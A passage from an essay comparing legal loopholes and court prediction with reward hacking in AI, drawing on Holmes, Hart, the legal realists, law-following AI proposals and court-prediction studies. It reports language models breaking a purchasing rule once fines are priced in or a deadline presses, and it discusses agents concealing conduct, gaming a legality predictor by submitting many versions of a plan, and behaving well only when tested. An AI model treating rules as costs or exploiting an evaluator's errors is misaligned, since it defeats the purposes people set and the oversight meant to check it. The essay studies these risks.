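Niblett and colleagues tested these ideas on 461 construction disputes decided by American state appeals courts between 1970 and 2005. All concerned the economic loss rule, which stops people from suing in tort (the law of civil wrongs outside contract) for a purely financial loss. For example, a homeowner who has to pay to refit badly installed windows can sue the builder only under their contract, but she can sue in tort if rain comes through the windows and ruins her furniture.

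The researchers read each opinion and recorded whether the court applied the rule or made an exception. Recording this instead of who won reduced the risk that the choice of which cases to litigate would distort the results. Courts applied the rule in about 63 percent of the disputes and a generally recognised exception, such as fraud, in about 25 percent. In the other 12 percent, they used what the researchers call an idiosyncratic exception, one that another court had rejected on similar facts.

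If the law was converging, idiosyncratic exceptions should have died out. They declined to about 10 percent of cases by the mid-1990s, then increased again. Niblett and colleagues remark that if they had written the paper ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had converged. They knew of nothing in the construction industry that explained the reversal.

State courts also diverged from one another. Colorado courts held that builders owed homeowners a duty in tort, while courts in neighbouring Utah held that they did not. New York courts made some exception in 16 percent of disputes and California courts in 53 percent. The researchers could not explain such differences by the states' economic growth, how they chose their judges, or the judges' politics. Experience helped a little, since idiosyncratic exceptions were more common in a state's first ten decisions than in later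 ones.

This is evidence against the optimistic models, particularly the idea that distinguishing cases refines the law, because these courts distinguished cases constantly. It doesn't refute the models, because the opinions may omit facts that justified different results. However, dissents were about twice as common when a court used an idiosyncratic exception (19 percent) as when it used a recognised one (9 percent), which suggests that some judges doubted these distinctions too. One judge-made rule in one industry also can't show how statutes develop, because a legislature can step in when courts misread a statute.

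Legislatures do override courts' readings of statutes, but less often than Eskridge's reply to his critics requires. In *End of the Dialogue?* (2013), Richard Hasen counted how often Congress overrode the Supreme Court's reading of a statute. The average fell from 12 in each two-year Congress between 1975 and 1990 to 5.8 in the 1990s and 2.8 between 2001 and 2012. Matthew Christiansen and Eskridge himself, using a different count in 2014, found that overrides peaked in the 1990s but also declined steeply after 1998. Congress did override *Gitlitz* within two years. But when Congress does nothing, its members may approve of the decision, disagree about what should replace it, or never have noticed it.

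### Learning from a criterion that moves

People who plan around court rulings are in the position of a learner whose reward changes while it learns. A simple learner keeps an estimate V of what an action is worth and adjusts it after each reward r:

V ← V + η × (r − V),

where the step size η is between 0 and 1. Suppose a scheme has always earned 1 and now earns 0 for good. With η = 0.1, the estimate is still about 0.35 after ten more attempts. With η = 0.5 it falls to 0.25 after two. But a learner with the larger step also overreacts when the criterion is stable and an evaluator has merely made a mistake, since one stray 0 halves its estimate.

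A learner can't determine from its rewards alone why its score changed. The evaluator may have corrected its criterion, bringing the proxy reward closer to an unchanged true reward. The goal itself may have changed. Or the change may be noise, with scores varying between evaluators or occasions without converging on anything. Only correction supports the claim that a court judges loopholes better than a fixed reward does. A fixed reward would have avoided the noise, and if the goal has changed, a court that follows the new one is no longer pursuing the goal the legislature set.

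Wolf and colleagues could recognise correction because their benchmark included the preferences that the reward models were supposed to learn. Nobody has such a benchmark for Title VII. Gorsuch would call *Bostock* a correction and Alito a change of goal, and choosing between them requires a theory of what the statute's goal is and who may revise it. *Bob Jones* is easier to classify as a change of goal, though one that Congress and the president had by then largely endorsed. The Commission's reversals on broadband followed elections, so they look like changes of goal too. The late rise in idiosyncratic exceptions to the economic loss rule looks mostly like noise, since courts disagreed on similar facts while the industry stayed much the same.

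Courts publish reasons for their decisions, which a numerical reward does not provide. A lawyer who reads that a scheme failed for want of a business purpose learns far more than one who reads only that it scored 0. But the published reasons are not always a reliable guide to why the judge ruled that way. In 1986 the Supreme Court endorsed the economic loss rule in a shipping case that did not bind state courts. State courts that cited the case in later construction disputes denied recovery 76 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for those that didn't. The case may have persuaded them, but Niblett and colleagues warn that some courts may have decided first and then added the citation to justify the result.

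## Does the view that law is what courts will decide remove the loophole?

Evelyn Gregory read the word "reorganization" as the Board of Tax Appeals did, and the Supreme Court later rejected that reading. Some legal thinkers would say she was wrong about the law from the start, because the law is whatever the courts will decide. On that view, she mispredicted the courts' decision and never had a loophole, so nothing in law resembles reward hacking.

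The idea comes from Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Massachusetts judge who later joined the US Supreme Court. He set it out in a lecture, *The Path of the Law* (1897).

### The bad man

Holmes described law as the business of predicting what courts will do. Courts can call on the whole power of the state, and people pay lawyers to tell them when they risk having it used against them. A lawyer doesn't mention that his client wore a white hat when he made a contract, because the hat won't change what the court does. In Holmes's view, statutes and textbooks state general rules because these make the predictions easier to remember.

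To keep law separate from morality, Holmes asked his audience to look at law as a bad man would. Such a man cares about material consequences, not principles of ethics or reason, so he wants to know what the courts are likely to do. Holmes largely agreed with him, and defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this definition, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make a person suffer for doing or failing to do something. For example, a duty to keep a contract means that you must pay damages if you break it.

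The bad man sees little difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount. Holmes compared someone who wrongfully takes property and can't return it with someone who takes property under a statute that allows it in exchange for payment. Both pay the property's fair value. Holmes found only two other legal consequences of calling one of these acts wrong, and he thought both insignificant.

Holmes denied that this was cynicism. He called the law a record of people's moral development, and said he was separating it from morals only so that students could learn it accurately.

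### What law is and why judges rule as they do

In the same lecture, Holmes also claimed that although judges write their decisions in the language of logic, a choice between competing policies lies behind the logic, often without the judge realizing it. This claim is about what causes rulings and doesn't depend on his definition of law. Someone could agree that policy drives judges' decisions and still believe that the statute is the law and that judges sometimes fail to follow it.

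The American legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s developed both claims. Jerome Frank, a lawyer and later a federal judge, took the definition furthest in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930). He argued that for any particular person and set of facts, no law exists until a court has decided, and that before then a lawyer can only guess. Karl Llewellyn, a law professor, wrote in *The Bramble Bush* (1930) that the law is what officials do about disputes, and he counted sheriffs, clerks and jailers among the officials. He later admitted that this was at best partly true.

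Brian Leiter, a contemporary legal philosopher, thinks critics have paid too much attention to these definitions. He reads the realists as offering mainly a theory of how judges decide. Their central claim, as he reads them, was that judges respond primarily to the facts of a case and what seems fair on those facts, rather than to legal rules. He adds that this claim requires some other idea of what law is. Anyone who says the legal rules did not determine a ruling must be able to identify those rules without looking at the ruling.

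If Leiter is right, realism doesn't have to include the view that law is what courts will decide. Realism could then explain why judges ruled against Gregory without implying anything about whether she had complied with the law.

### The argument that loopholes do not exist

Someone who takes Holmes's definition literally could argue as follows:

1. A loophole is conduct that the law permits although it defeats the law's purpose.
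2. The law is what courts will decide.
3. Courts decide according to purpose.
4. Courts will therefore condemn any conduct that defeats the law's purpose, so the law does not permit it, and loopholes do not exist.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it depends partly on the opening definition of a loophole. If a loophole is instead conduct that fits the words of a rule but defeats its purpose, Gregory's plan was a loophole regardless of what the courts did. The argument could then show at most that loopholes never succeed.

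Courts don't always decide according to purpose, so even that is too strong. The Supreme Court let David Gitlitz keep a double tax benefit because the statute's text allowed it. If law is what courts will decide, Gitlitz was legally entitled to his windfall, and anyone who thinks it defeated the statute's purpose has found a loophole even by the argument's own definition. Leiter's reading further weakens the premise that courts follow purpose. If judges respond mainly to facts and fairness, they will often protect a statute's purpose, but only when it fits their sense of fairness.

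Defining law as what courts will decide has a different problem, because most conduct never reaches a court. Suppose courts would condemn a scheme whenever it was challenged, but only one user in 20 faces a challenge. The scheme is unlawful every time if law is what courts would decide if somebody asked them. But if law is what they will in fact decide, they will condemn only 5 percent of the users and never rule on the rest. In the formula for remedies, d is the chance of being challenged and q is the chance of losing once challenged. A lawyer who wants to know whether the scheme is lawful needs q, while the bad man cares about d × q.

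Alschuler (1997), in *The Descending Trail*, lists the prediction theory and the bad man's perspective as separate though closely related ideas, and this example shows why the difference matters. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) quotes Alschuler's warning, from the same article, that people who adopt the bad man's perspective routinely assume that a law they can easily evade is not law, and come to see nothing wrong with using loopholes. A view meant to abolish loopholes may therefore make people more willing to look for them.

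Defining law as what courts would decide seems better than defining it as what they will decide, since it at least covers conduct nobody litigates. But the ruling could still differ from the statute's purpose. Suppose an adviser compares three plans under the statute that Gregory used, with invented chances of success.

| Plan | Fits the words? | Chance that a court allows it | Serves the purpose? |
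|---|---|---|---|
| A real division of a business, with poor records | Yes | 0.7 | Yes |
| A company that lasts six days and does no business | Yes | 0.1 | No |
| The same company, kept for two years with a small shop inside | Yes | 0.8 | No |

The statute's wording does not distinguish between these plans. The predicted ruling is a better guide because it ranks the real division far above the six-day company. But it ranks the company with the shop higher still, because the shop gives a judge something that looks like a business purpose. An adviser who moves a client from the real division to the company with the shop improves the predicted ruling but defeats the statute's purpose. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable when it conflicts with the true reward in this way.

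Under this view, the predicted ruling becomes the new proxy. The planner's target can still differ from the law's purpose, but he now studies judges as well as the text.

### Hart and the scorer

H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, made the best-known objections to the prediction theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961). One is that a judge who has to decide whether Gregory's plan was a reorganization can't find the answer by predicting her own ruling, because her ruling is what she is trying to settle. She has to treat the statute as a reason for deciding one way or the other. A trial judge can predict what an appeals court would do, but the judges of the highest court have no higher court to predict.

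Hart also compared a court to the scorer in a game. Players can keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. If they appoint an official scorer whose decisions are final, those decisions stand even when they are wrong. They can be wrong because the scorer is supposed to apply the same rule as before. Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer decides. In that game the scorer can't make a mistake, and players can only predict the score.

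Hart compares courts to a game's official scorer, whose rulings are final but can be wrong. *Gitlitz* is binding, but Justice Breyer could sensibly say in dissent that the majority had misread the tax code. If law were only what the Court decides, his dissent would have been just an incorrect prediction of the Court's decision.

Hart accepted that judges have choices to make. The article *Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out that he described courts as creating rules where existing ones don't settle the case, and claimed only that this falls short of scorer's discretion. Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* discusses an earlier essay, from 1956, in which Hart treated discretion as a reasoned, constrained way of deciding, between arbitrary choice and applying a definite rule. Hand's opinion in Gregory's case fits this description fairly well. The statute's wording did not require his conclusion,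 but he defended it with reasons that another judge could examine and reject.

Hart's other main objection is that the prediction theory leaves out the "internal point of view", his term for the attitude of people who accept a rule and use it to guide and criticise conduct. A driver who accepts the speed limit treats it as a reason to slow down even on an empty road, while the bad man sees only a chance of a fine. Hart's chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* explains that a legal system needs more than the bad man's attitude to courts because officials can't direct each person separately. Law therefore depends on many people who can recognise for themselves which situations a general rule covers.

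### Replies for the realists

The objection that the definition is circular for a judge works only if Holmes meant it for judges. He was talking about what lawyers need to know to advise clients, and a lawyer can predict a ruling without circularity. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, similarly warns against treating Holmes as an early version of Hart or Frank. Luban thinks Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate the conclusions he meant to establish.

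Leiter replies that Hart attacked a theory about the concept of law that the realists mostly did not hold. The realists' claims about how judges decide can still be true even if law cannot be defined as a prediction of what courts will decide.

In *Legal Realism as Theory of Law* (2005), Michael Steven Green argues that the realists did have a theory of law, and that it was more plausible than Hart allowed. In his reading, they doubted that a legal rule gives anyone a reason to comply simply because it is the law. A judge who follows a statute would then need another reason to do so, such as fairness to people who relied on it or the wish to avoid reversal. This answers Hart's point about the judge, because following the statute doesn't show that the statute by itself binds her.

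These replies make realism easier to defend but don't rescue the argument that it removes the loophole. If Holmes's definition is advice for lawyers, it doesn't settle what the law was when Gregory acted. If Leiter is right, the argument has no definition of law to rely on. Green's reading keeps a realist theory of law but gives no reason to expect that judges will always follow a statute's purpose.

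### A standard outside the score

Hart's game of scorer's discretion describes training well, because the reward for an attempt is by definition the number that the reward function gives it. The boat in the lagoon therefore earned its points, and nobody could correct the total by arguing that the function's rule had been misapplied.

The boat's behaviour counts as reward hacking only because the designers wanted something else, a finished race. If we defined the true reward J₂ as whatever the evaluator outputs, it would equal the proxy J₁, and the definition by Skalse and colleagues would require two policies with

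J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₁(π) > J₁(π′),

which is impossible. Reward hacking would disappear, but the boat would still be on fire in the lagoon.

On the realist view that law is what courts will decide, their rulings are the only measure of the law. Conduct that meets that measure can't also fall short of the law, so a realist needs a standard outside the rulings to describe a loophole.

Holmes and Llewellyn both had a standard for criticising rulings. Later in *The Path of the Law*, Holmes criticised judges for neglecting their duty to weigh social benefits. Llewellyn's 1931 article *Some Realism About Realism* described law as a means to social ends and called for each part of it to be judged by its purpose and effects. It proposed separating the study of what courts do from the question of what they ought to do, but only temporarily. A realist of this kind who takes Holmes's definition literally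 can't say that a ruling gets the law wrong, but can still say that it lets a taxpayer defeat a statute's purpose. The comparison with reward hacking doesn't need the first claim, because the designers of the boat race could object to the result without showing that the game had miscounted its points.

A statute's purpose is a less certain standard than a finishing line because, as Judge Eid argued in *Liberty Global*, a statute may reflect several purposes at once. People can disagree about whether Gitlitz exploited a loophole even when they agree about everything the Court did. But if a statute's purpose is whatever courts say it is, there is no outside standard to support the claim that courts protect purposes better than fixed rewards do.

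### Bad men and law-following machines

The same dispute arises over how AI systems should treat the law. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss AI agents, systems that could do anything a person can do at a computer. They propose that, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, the law should require developers to build "law-following AIs", agents that refuse to take illegal actions for the people who direct them.

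They call the alternative an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would probably do its principal more harm than good. This resembles Holmes's bad man, but a footnote points to Luban's "very bad man", who may fit better. Holmes's bad man breaks a contract and pays the damages, while the very bad man breaks it, refuses to pay and obstructs the people who try to collect. An agent that could hide its conduct would have reason to behave like the very bad man, because hiding, like complying, reduces the expected penalty.

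O'Keefe and colleagues prefer Hart's internal point of view as a model. They leave open whether an AI system could really hold that attitude, but argue that developers can design one to act as if the law imposed obligations on it. Society can choose not to deploy bad agents, even though it has to live with some bad people.

An agent that wants to obey the law has to work out what the law requires. It could use its own judgement, but it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, because this ties it to an institution people already accept as an authority. This approach doesn't depend on Holmes's definition of law as a prediction of what courts will do, since a prediction can be useful evidence of the law without being the law.

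They warn that some rules that bind the government are unlikely ever to come before a court, so an agent would have little to predict. They also warn that when the agent predicts an outcome, it must not count its own power to corrupt it. The agent could improve its prospects by bribing a judge, hiding evidence, lying under oath or persuading the president to pardon it, but none of these would make its conduct legal.

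American judges already make predictions under this kind of restriction. When a federal court has to apply state law and the state's decisions are unclear, it makes an "Erie guess" about how the state's highest court would rule. It could not properly base that guess on the deciding justice's habit of taking bribes, even if doing so made the guess more accurate. The relevant prediction is therefore what a court would decide on the true facts and for proper reasons, and judging which reasons are proper again requires a standard outside the ruling.

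Kolt also favours the internal point of view and gives three reasons for doubting that sanctions can make AI agents obey the law. Developers may not want to build in penalties that cost them business. People may be unable to disable or destroy agents more capable than themselves. Even if they could, the threat might not deter an agent, because its motives may differ greatly from those of a person or a company.

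Kolt uses a scenario from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, in which somebody gives an AI system all the world's financial information and laws and tells it to make as much profit as it legally can. Schneier expects it to find new exploits, some of them so complex that people would never notice them. Penalties would do little to deter exploits that nobody notices. Kolt argues that an agent with an internal point of view might respect the spirit of the law as well as its letter.

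Someone can accept a rule as a genuine obligation and still read it literally. Judge Eid takes statutes seriously by applying their words. An agent could likewise refuse every illegal act, even when unobserved, and in good conscience use every benefit the text allows. The internal point of view therefore addresses evasion better than it addresses loopholes, because closing loopholes also requires some commitment to the law's purpose. Kolt also notes that developers would have to tell an agent that regards itself as bound from one that only behaves well when tested, which is difficult because agents tend to find shortcuts through such tests.

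Kolt lists two articles as more optimistic about a design based on Holmes's view. In *Amoral Machines* (2017), Bryan Casey argues that companies will design robots with legal liability in mind, so the law's incentives can govern machines that have no morals. *Remedies for Robots* (2019), by Mark Lemley and Casey, extends the discussion to court orders and damages. But Kolt also cites *Remedies for Robots* for the doubt that sanctions would deter AI agents, and O'Keefe and colleagues cite it for arguments similar to their own, so it can't be classed simply as optimistic.

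A design like the bad man has one advantage, in that a legislature can influence its behaviour by adjusting penalties. But the design is only as good as those penalties and the chance that they will be enforced.

### Twelve chatbots and a fine

Existing models can behave like either Holmes's bad man or Hart's rule-follower, depending on the model and the wording of the rule. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested this with 12 language models. Each played a purchasing assistant in a simulated company's Slack workspace, with instructions to care about cost and delivery time. An employee asked it to choose a toner cartridge supplier.

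Two of the five suppliers held a certificate for environmental management, and the cheaper of the two charged $5,200. The cheapest uncertified supplier charged $2,800 and delivered better goods sooner. The researchers put one of three descriptions of a state regulation on purchases over $1,000 in the model's instructions: a command to use certified suppliers, a neutral statement that a regulation existed, or a statement that compliance was optional. They also varied the penalty, from no mention of a fine to a $7,200 fine with a likely audit, and ran each combination 25 times.

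The small fine was $2,400, exactly what the company would save by using the cheapest supplier, and the instructions said that an audit was unlikely. Breaking the rule would therefore save money on average unless a fine was certain. With the $7,200 fine, it would save money only if the chance of being fined was below one in three.

When the instructions commanded compliance and mentioned no fine, 10 of the 12 models chose a certified supplier every time, and the other two did so in 96 and 83 percent of trials. A model that only weighed penalties should have complied least in this condition. Adding the small fine reduced compliance in some models. The table gives the percentage of compliant choices for five of them.

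| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral notice, no fine | Neutral notice, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 100 | 81 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 71 | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 10 |

Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seemed to treat the fine as a price. This explanation fits Gemini 3 Flash well, because the model behaved like the bad man only after it was told what the fine was. Its compliance under a command fell from 100 to 34 percent with the small fine and returned to 100 percent when the fine was large and an audit likely.

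Five of the 12 models still complied every time when the request was worded as a command and the penalty was the small fine, although Okamoto and colleagues write that penalty information substantially reduced compliance in all the models. Several of the smaller drops could be due to chance, since 25 trials leave a range of uncertainty about 20 percentage points wide. Over all the wordings and penalties, compliance ranged from 43.5 percent for the worst model to 89.5 percent for the best.

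The small fine also came with news that audits were unlikely, so the design can't separate the effect of pricing the violation from that of learning that the state hardly enforces the rule. Either effect would support the worry about Holmesian agents, but the two suggest different remedies. If the fine itself is the problem, a company should leave fines out of an agent's instructions, as Okamoto and colleagues recommend for some models, whereas a credible threat of enforcement might work better if the problem is weak enforcement. When the researchers combined the neutral notice and small fine with news that another company had been fined, Grok's compliance rose from 8 to 92 percent.

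Pressures unrelated to penalties also reduced compliance. With the neutral notice and the small fine, an employee's mention of an urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9 percent or less. Adding an instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asked restored only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, to 100 percent. An agent that gives up a rule because a colleague is in a hurry isn't calculating like Holmes's bad man, and it hasn't accepted the rule in Hart's sense either.

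The models mostly broke the rule openly, mentioning the regulation in their stated reasoning in 96 percent of 6,743 violations. Gregory, by contrast, had an argument that she had complied. A model that is told to use certified suppliers and picks an uncertified one has not found a gap in the wording. The experiment is evidence about whether models treat rules as obligations or as costs. A test of loopholes would need a supplier that satisfied the wording of the regulation but polluted as much as the others.

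## Predicting court rulings as a guide to lawful action

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could rely on predicted court rulings. The agent would describe its plan to a predictor, a program trained on past cases, which would estimate the probability that a court would condemn the plan if somebody challenged it. The agent would go ahead only if that probability fell below the threshold its developer or owner had chosen.

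### A score and a threshold

Suppose a company's agent considers four tax plans, and the predictor estimates the chance of an adverse ruling at 5, 25, 60 and 90 percent. The threshold alone determines how many plans the agent carries out.

| Threshold | Reason for choosing it | Plans that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Act only when the plan is very probably lawful | One |
| 50 percent | Act when the plan is more likely lawful than not | Two |
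| 83 percent | Act when the plan pays on average, if a challenge is certain and losing costs the tax plus a 20 percent penalty | Three |
| None | The same, if the authority challenges only half of such plans | Four |

The 83 percent comes from setting the expected payoff to zero, which gives q = 1/(d × m) = 1/1.2. In the last row, even a plan that was sure to lose in court would keep 40 percent of its gain on average, so no prediction would rule it out. The predictor is equally accurate in every row, but a threshold of 10 percent makes the agent cautious, while one of 83 percent lets it do what a court would probably condemn. A developer who wants a law-abiding agent therefore has to set the threshold without regard to the chance of a challenge.

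Human advisers use thresholds too. An American taxpayer can often avoid the ordinary 20 percent penalty for underpaying tax if he had "substantial authority" for his position, and Treasury regulations allow this even when the position was more likely wrong than right. The defence doesn't cover transactions that lack economic substance.

A cautious threshold still permits many violations if an agent acts often. If courts reviewed 1,000 plans the agent had carried out, each with an accurately predicted 9 percent chance of being ruled unlawful, they would rule against about 90 of them.

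### What the early studies predicted

In 2016, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues trained a model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, using 584 judgments on torture, fair trials and private life with the verdicts removed. The model was right 79 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time, because the researchers chose equal numbers of violations and non-violations. The court's account of the facts was especially useful for prediction.

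In 2017, Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman built a model to predict US Supreme Court rulings, using a database of about 28,000 case outcomes from 1816 to 2015. For each term, they trained the model only on earlier terms. It correctly predicted 70.2 percent of case outcomes and 71.9 percent of individual justices' votes. Over the last century, it was nearly five percentage points more accurate than a simple rule based on how often the Court had recently reversed lower courts.

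Masha Medvedeva, a researcher in legal technology, and several colleagues have argued that many such studies classify judgments courts have already written rather than forecast new ones. A judge who has decided a case tends to describe the facts in a way that supports the result. When they trained models on documents that the European court had published before ruling, performance dropped. Part of the drop may instead be due to facts that later mattered but were missing from the earlier documents.

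In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured how much finished judgments reveal about the outcome. For 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, they tried to predict from a short summary of the facts whether the claimant won, lost or got some other result. They scored predictions on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines false alarms and misses for each outcome. A simple model that counted three-word phrases scored 0.62, while two doctoral students specialising in employment law scored about 0.51 using the same summaries.

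A language model then marked 200 of the 5,000 phrases as likely to reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to". A predictor given only those phrases scored 0.56, higher than the students. But when Watson and colleagues removed them from the full set and retrained the predictor, its score barely fell, so it did not need them. They conclude that finished judgments are usable if researchers audit them first.

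That seems a little generous, because deleting phrases doesn't undo a judge's choice of which facts to mention. The list of giveaway phrases is also doubtful. It includes "unauthorised deduction from", which is what a claim about withheld wages is called even before it is decided. When a law professor and a doctoral candidate checked 30 phrases, the language model agreed with the professor on only 53 percent and with the candidate on 67 percent.

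### Forecasts made before the ruling

A cleaner test uses cases decided after the model's training ended. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) gave Llama 3.1, a language model released in July 2024, further training on about 1,000 Supreme Court decisions from the 2010 to 2023 terms. For each case in the term that began in October 2024, the model estimated the chance that each justice would vote to reverse, using information from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument. Stiglitz also reran older methods on the same term.

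| Method, 2024 term | Cases right (percent) | Votes right (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess "reverse" | 73 | 65 |
| Six-feature model from 2004, rerun | 72 | 68 |
| Katz, Bommarito and Blackman's model, rerun | 75 | 68 |
| The same, using only facts known at oral argument | 73 | 68 |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 71 | 70 |
| Stiglitz's model | 82 | 74 |
| People on a prediction website | 76 | about 80 |

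The Court reverses most of the decisions it agrees to review, so always guessing reversal would have been right in 41 of the 56 cases. The new model was right in 46, but with so few cases its underlying accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between about 70 and 90 percent. It correctly predicted only 7 of the 15 affirmances. Stiglitz also used other language models to extract information from the filings, and if any of them had been exposed to the decisions, the extracted information might have contained clues to the outcomes.

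An agent with a threshold needs good probabilities more than a high share of correct guesses. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, outcomes it gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. The model's probabilities for votes differed from the actual frequencies by about six percentage points on average. Stiglitz also reports a Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 or 0), where lower is better. The model scored 0.17 on votes, compared with 0.35 for always predicting reversal with certainty. Giving every vote the term's actual reversal rate of 65 percent is a fairer comparison and would score about 0.23, so the model's advantage there is smaller.

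Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested four general-purpose models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, on every case argued in the following term. They found that standard measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on individual justices came from the justices' usual ideological alignments, and the models predicted ideological splits in politically charged cases that the Court then resolved on narrow technical grounds. A forecast based on the justices' politics can be right about the winner without helping an agent identify which feature of its plan would make the plan unlawful.

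One case from that term, *Chatrie v. United States*, concerned police use of location data from mobile phones. After the oral argument, the National Law Review published forecasts from three commercial legal AI products. All three predicted that the Court would reverse the decision against Okello Chatrie, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, recalls that the Associated Press had interpreted the same argument as leaning towards the police. The Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's records was a search. The products did better than the reporters here, but a single case is weak evidence of how accurate either generally is.

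### Conduct that no court has seen

The best-performing model in the 2024 term had both sides' briefs, the lower court's decision and the justices' questions from about an hour of oral argument. Without the oral argument, it did slightly worse than always guessing "reverse". An agent that is still planning has none of these materials. It has its own description of what it intends to do, and it can't know which facts an opponent would later uncover.

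The tasks also differ, because Stiglitz's model estimates whether the Supreme Court will reverse another court, while the agent has to determine whether its plan is lawful.

Supreme Court cases are probably among the hardest in the legal system to predict, so a predictor that does poorly on them may still judge everyday conduct well. Most of what a company does in a day is plainly lawful, and a predictor might be right about nearly all of it. But nobody can confirm this from court records, because the disputes that reach judgment are unrepresentative, and the conduct on which the agent most needs advice may never have produced a ruling.

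Accuracy can fall further when the agent designs its conduct to get a good score. Suppose an agent can write 100 versions of a scheme, each with a true 50 percent chance of condemnation. The predictor is right on average but makes independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A single version then has only a 2.3 percent chance of scoring below 30 percent. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

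1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

The best version will typically score about 25 percent. With 1,000 versions it will score about 18 percent, but its true chance of condemnation will still be 50 percent. Keeping the version with the lowest score selects for the predictor's mistakes as well as for lawful plans, even if the agent intends no deception.

Real prediction errors are rarely random. If a predictor gives too much weight to a small shop inside an otherwise empty company, it will do so every time, and an agent that searches long enough will find that error. The agent can also influence the prediction through wording, because it writes the description the predictor uses and the tribunal models relied on short phrases. A developer could limit how many versions an agent may submit, or have a separate system describe the plan. These measures would reduce the problem but would not correct the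 predictor's consistent errors.

### When predictions change the rulings

Legal forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, can affect what they predict, because people who read them may change what they do and which cases they bring. Much of this is welcome. Stiglitz expects that people who understand their obligations will comply more often, and that opponents who see the same forecast will settle more easily. In an experiment by Benjamin Chen and Anthony Niblett, forecasts brought people's beliefs about the outcome closer together, which supports the point about settlement.

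To reconsider old decisions, however, courts need people to bring cases that seem likely to lose. Suppose a predictor trained on past rulings gives a type of claim a 10 percent chance, and lawyers advise against suing below 30 percent. If judges' views then change and the claim would now win half the time, nobody brings the case that would reveal the change, so the predictor keeps giving 10 percent.

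Stiglitz's historical example is *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Supreme Court held racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional. A model trained on earlier cases would probably have predicted that the plaintiffs would lose, and even Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case, doubted that the justices were ready. Because the lawyers went ahead anyway, Stiglitz expects prediction to slow legal change but not stop it. Agents with a fixed risk threshold might slow it more, because somebody often has to act against the prevailing reading of a statute before a court can revisit it, and an agent that never takes more than a 10 percent risk will not do so.

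Judges may also read the forecasts. In March 2026, Chief Justice Roberts expressed concern that ruling against a confident prediction might take "a great deal of courage". If judges do defer to a predictor, its measured accuracy will rise even though the predictor itself is no better. McBride, in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, argues that such systems influence the law without anyone mistaking them for judges, because they shape lawyers' research and advice, which in turn affect what clients do. She also notes that few commercial products offered predictions of judgments when she wrote, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, so much of this influence was still only expected.

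The loop may partly correct itself. Stiglitz points out that if the predictor gets worse because there are fewer rulings, people will misjudge their chances more often and end up in court again, which produces new rulings.

### Micro-directives and the legal singularity

In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett proposed building prediction into the law through "micro-directives". The legislature would state a goal, a machine would predict what serves it in each situation, and people would receive a specific command before they acted. If the law required only that people drive safely, a driver might see a speed limit on her dashboard calculated for her car, the rain and the traffic at that moment. In Kaplow's terms, she would get the clarity of a rule with the fit of a standard, and nobody would have to wait for a court.

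In *The Path of the Law: Towards Legal Singularity* (2016), whose title borrows from Holmes, Benjamin Alarie predicted that data and better methods of inference would eventually make legal uncertainty obsolete. People would still dispute what happened, but rarely how the law applied to it. Alarie co-founded Blue J, which sells predictions in tax law.

Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher, replied in 2018 that the uncertainty in law is "not a drawback but, rather, an asset". Because legal texts are open to argument, a person can contest how they apply to her, and a court has to answer with reasons. A prediction uses past arguments without adding new ones. Frank Pasquale and Glyn Cashwell, criticizing mainly the study by Aletras and colleagues, called the predictive approach a "jurisprudence of behaviourism". It treats the judge as a box that turns inputs into outputs, which leaves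 no room for persuading her.

These objections are strongest against predictions that replace rulings, and weaker against predictions used as advice. Lawyers have always sold such advice, and people without a lawyer might now get it cheaply. Hildebrandt herself, as McBride quotes her, accepts that autonomy and accountability depend on being able to foresee the effects of what we do.

If obeying a micro-directive is a complete defence, no court asks afterwards whether the conduct served the legislature's goal, and a driver who finds a flaw in the calculation can exploit it without liability. The law would then work like a reward function, far more detailed than the points in the boat race but just as fixed when the driver acts. Casey and Niblett could let courts review conduct that obeyed a command, but drivers would then be uncertain again about whether they were acting lawfully. Alarie's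 complete law resembles the complete contingent contract, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat as an ideal that nobody can write.

### Asking the authority first

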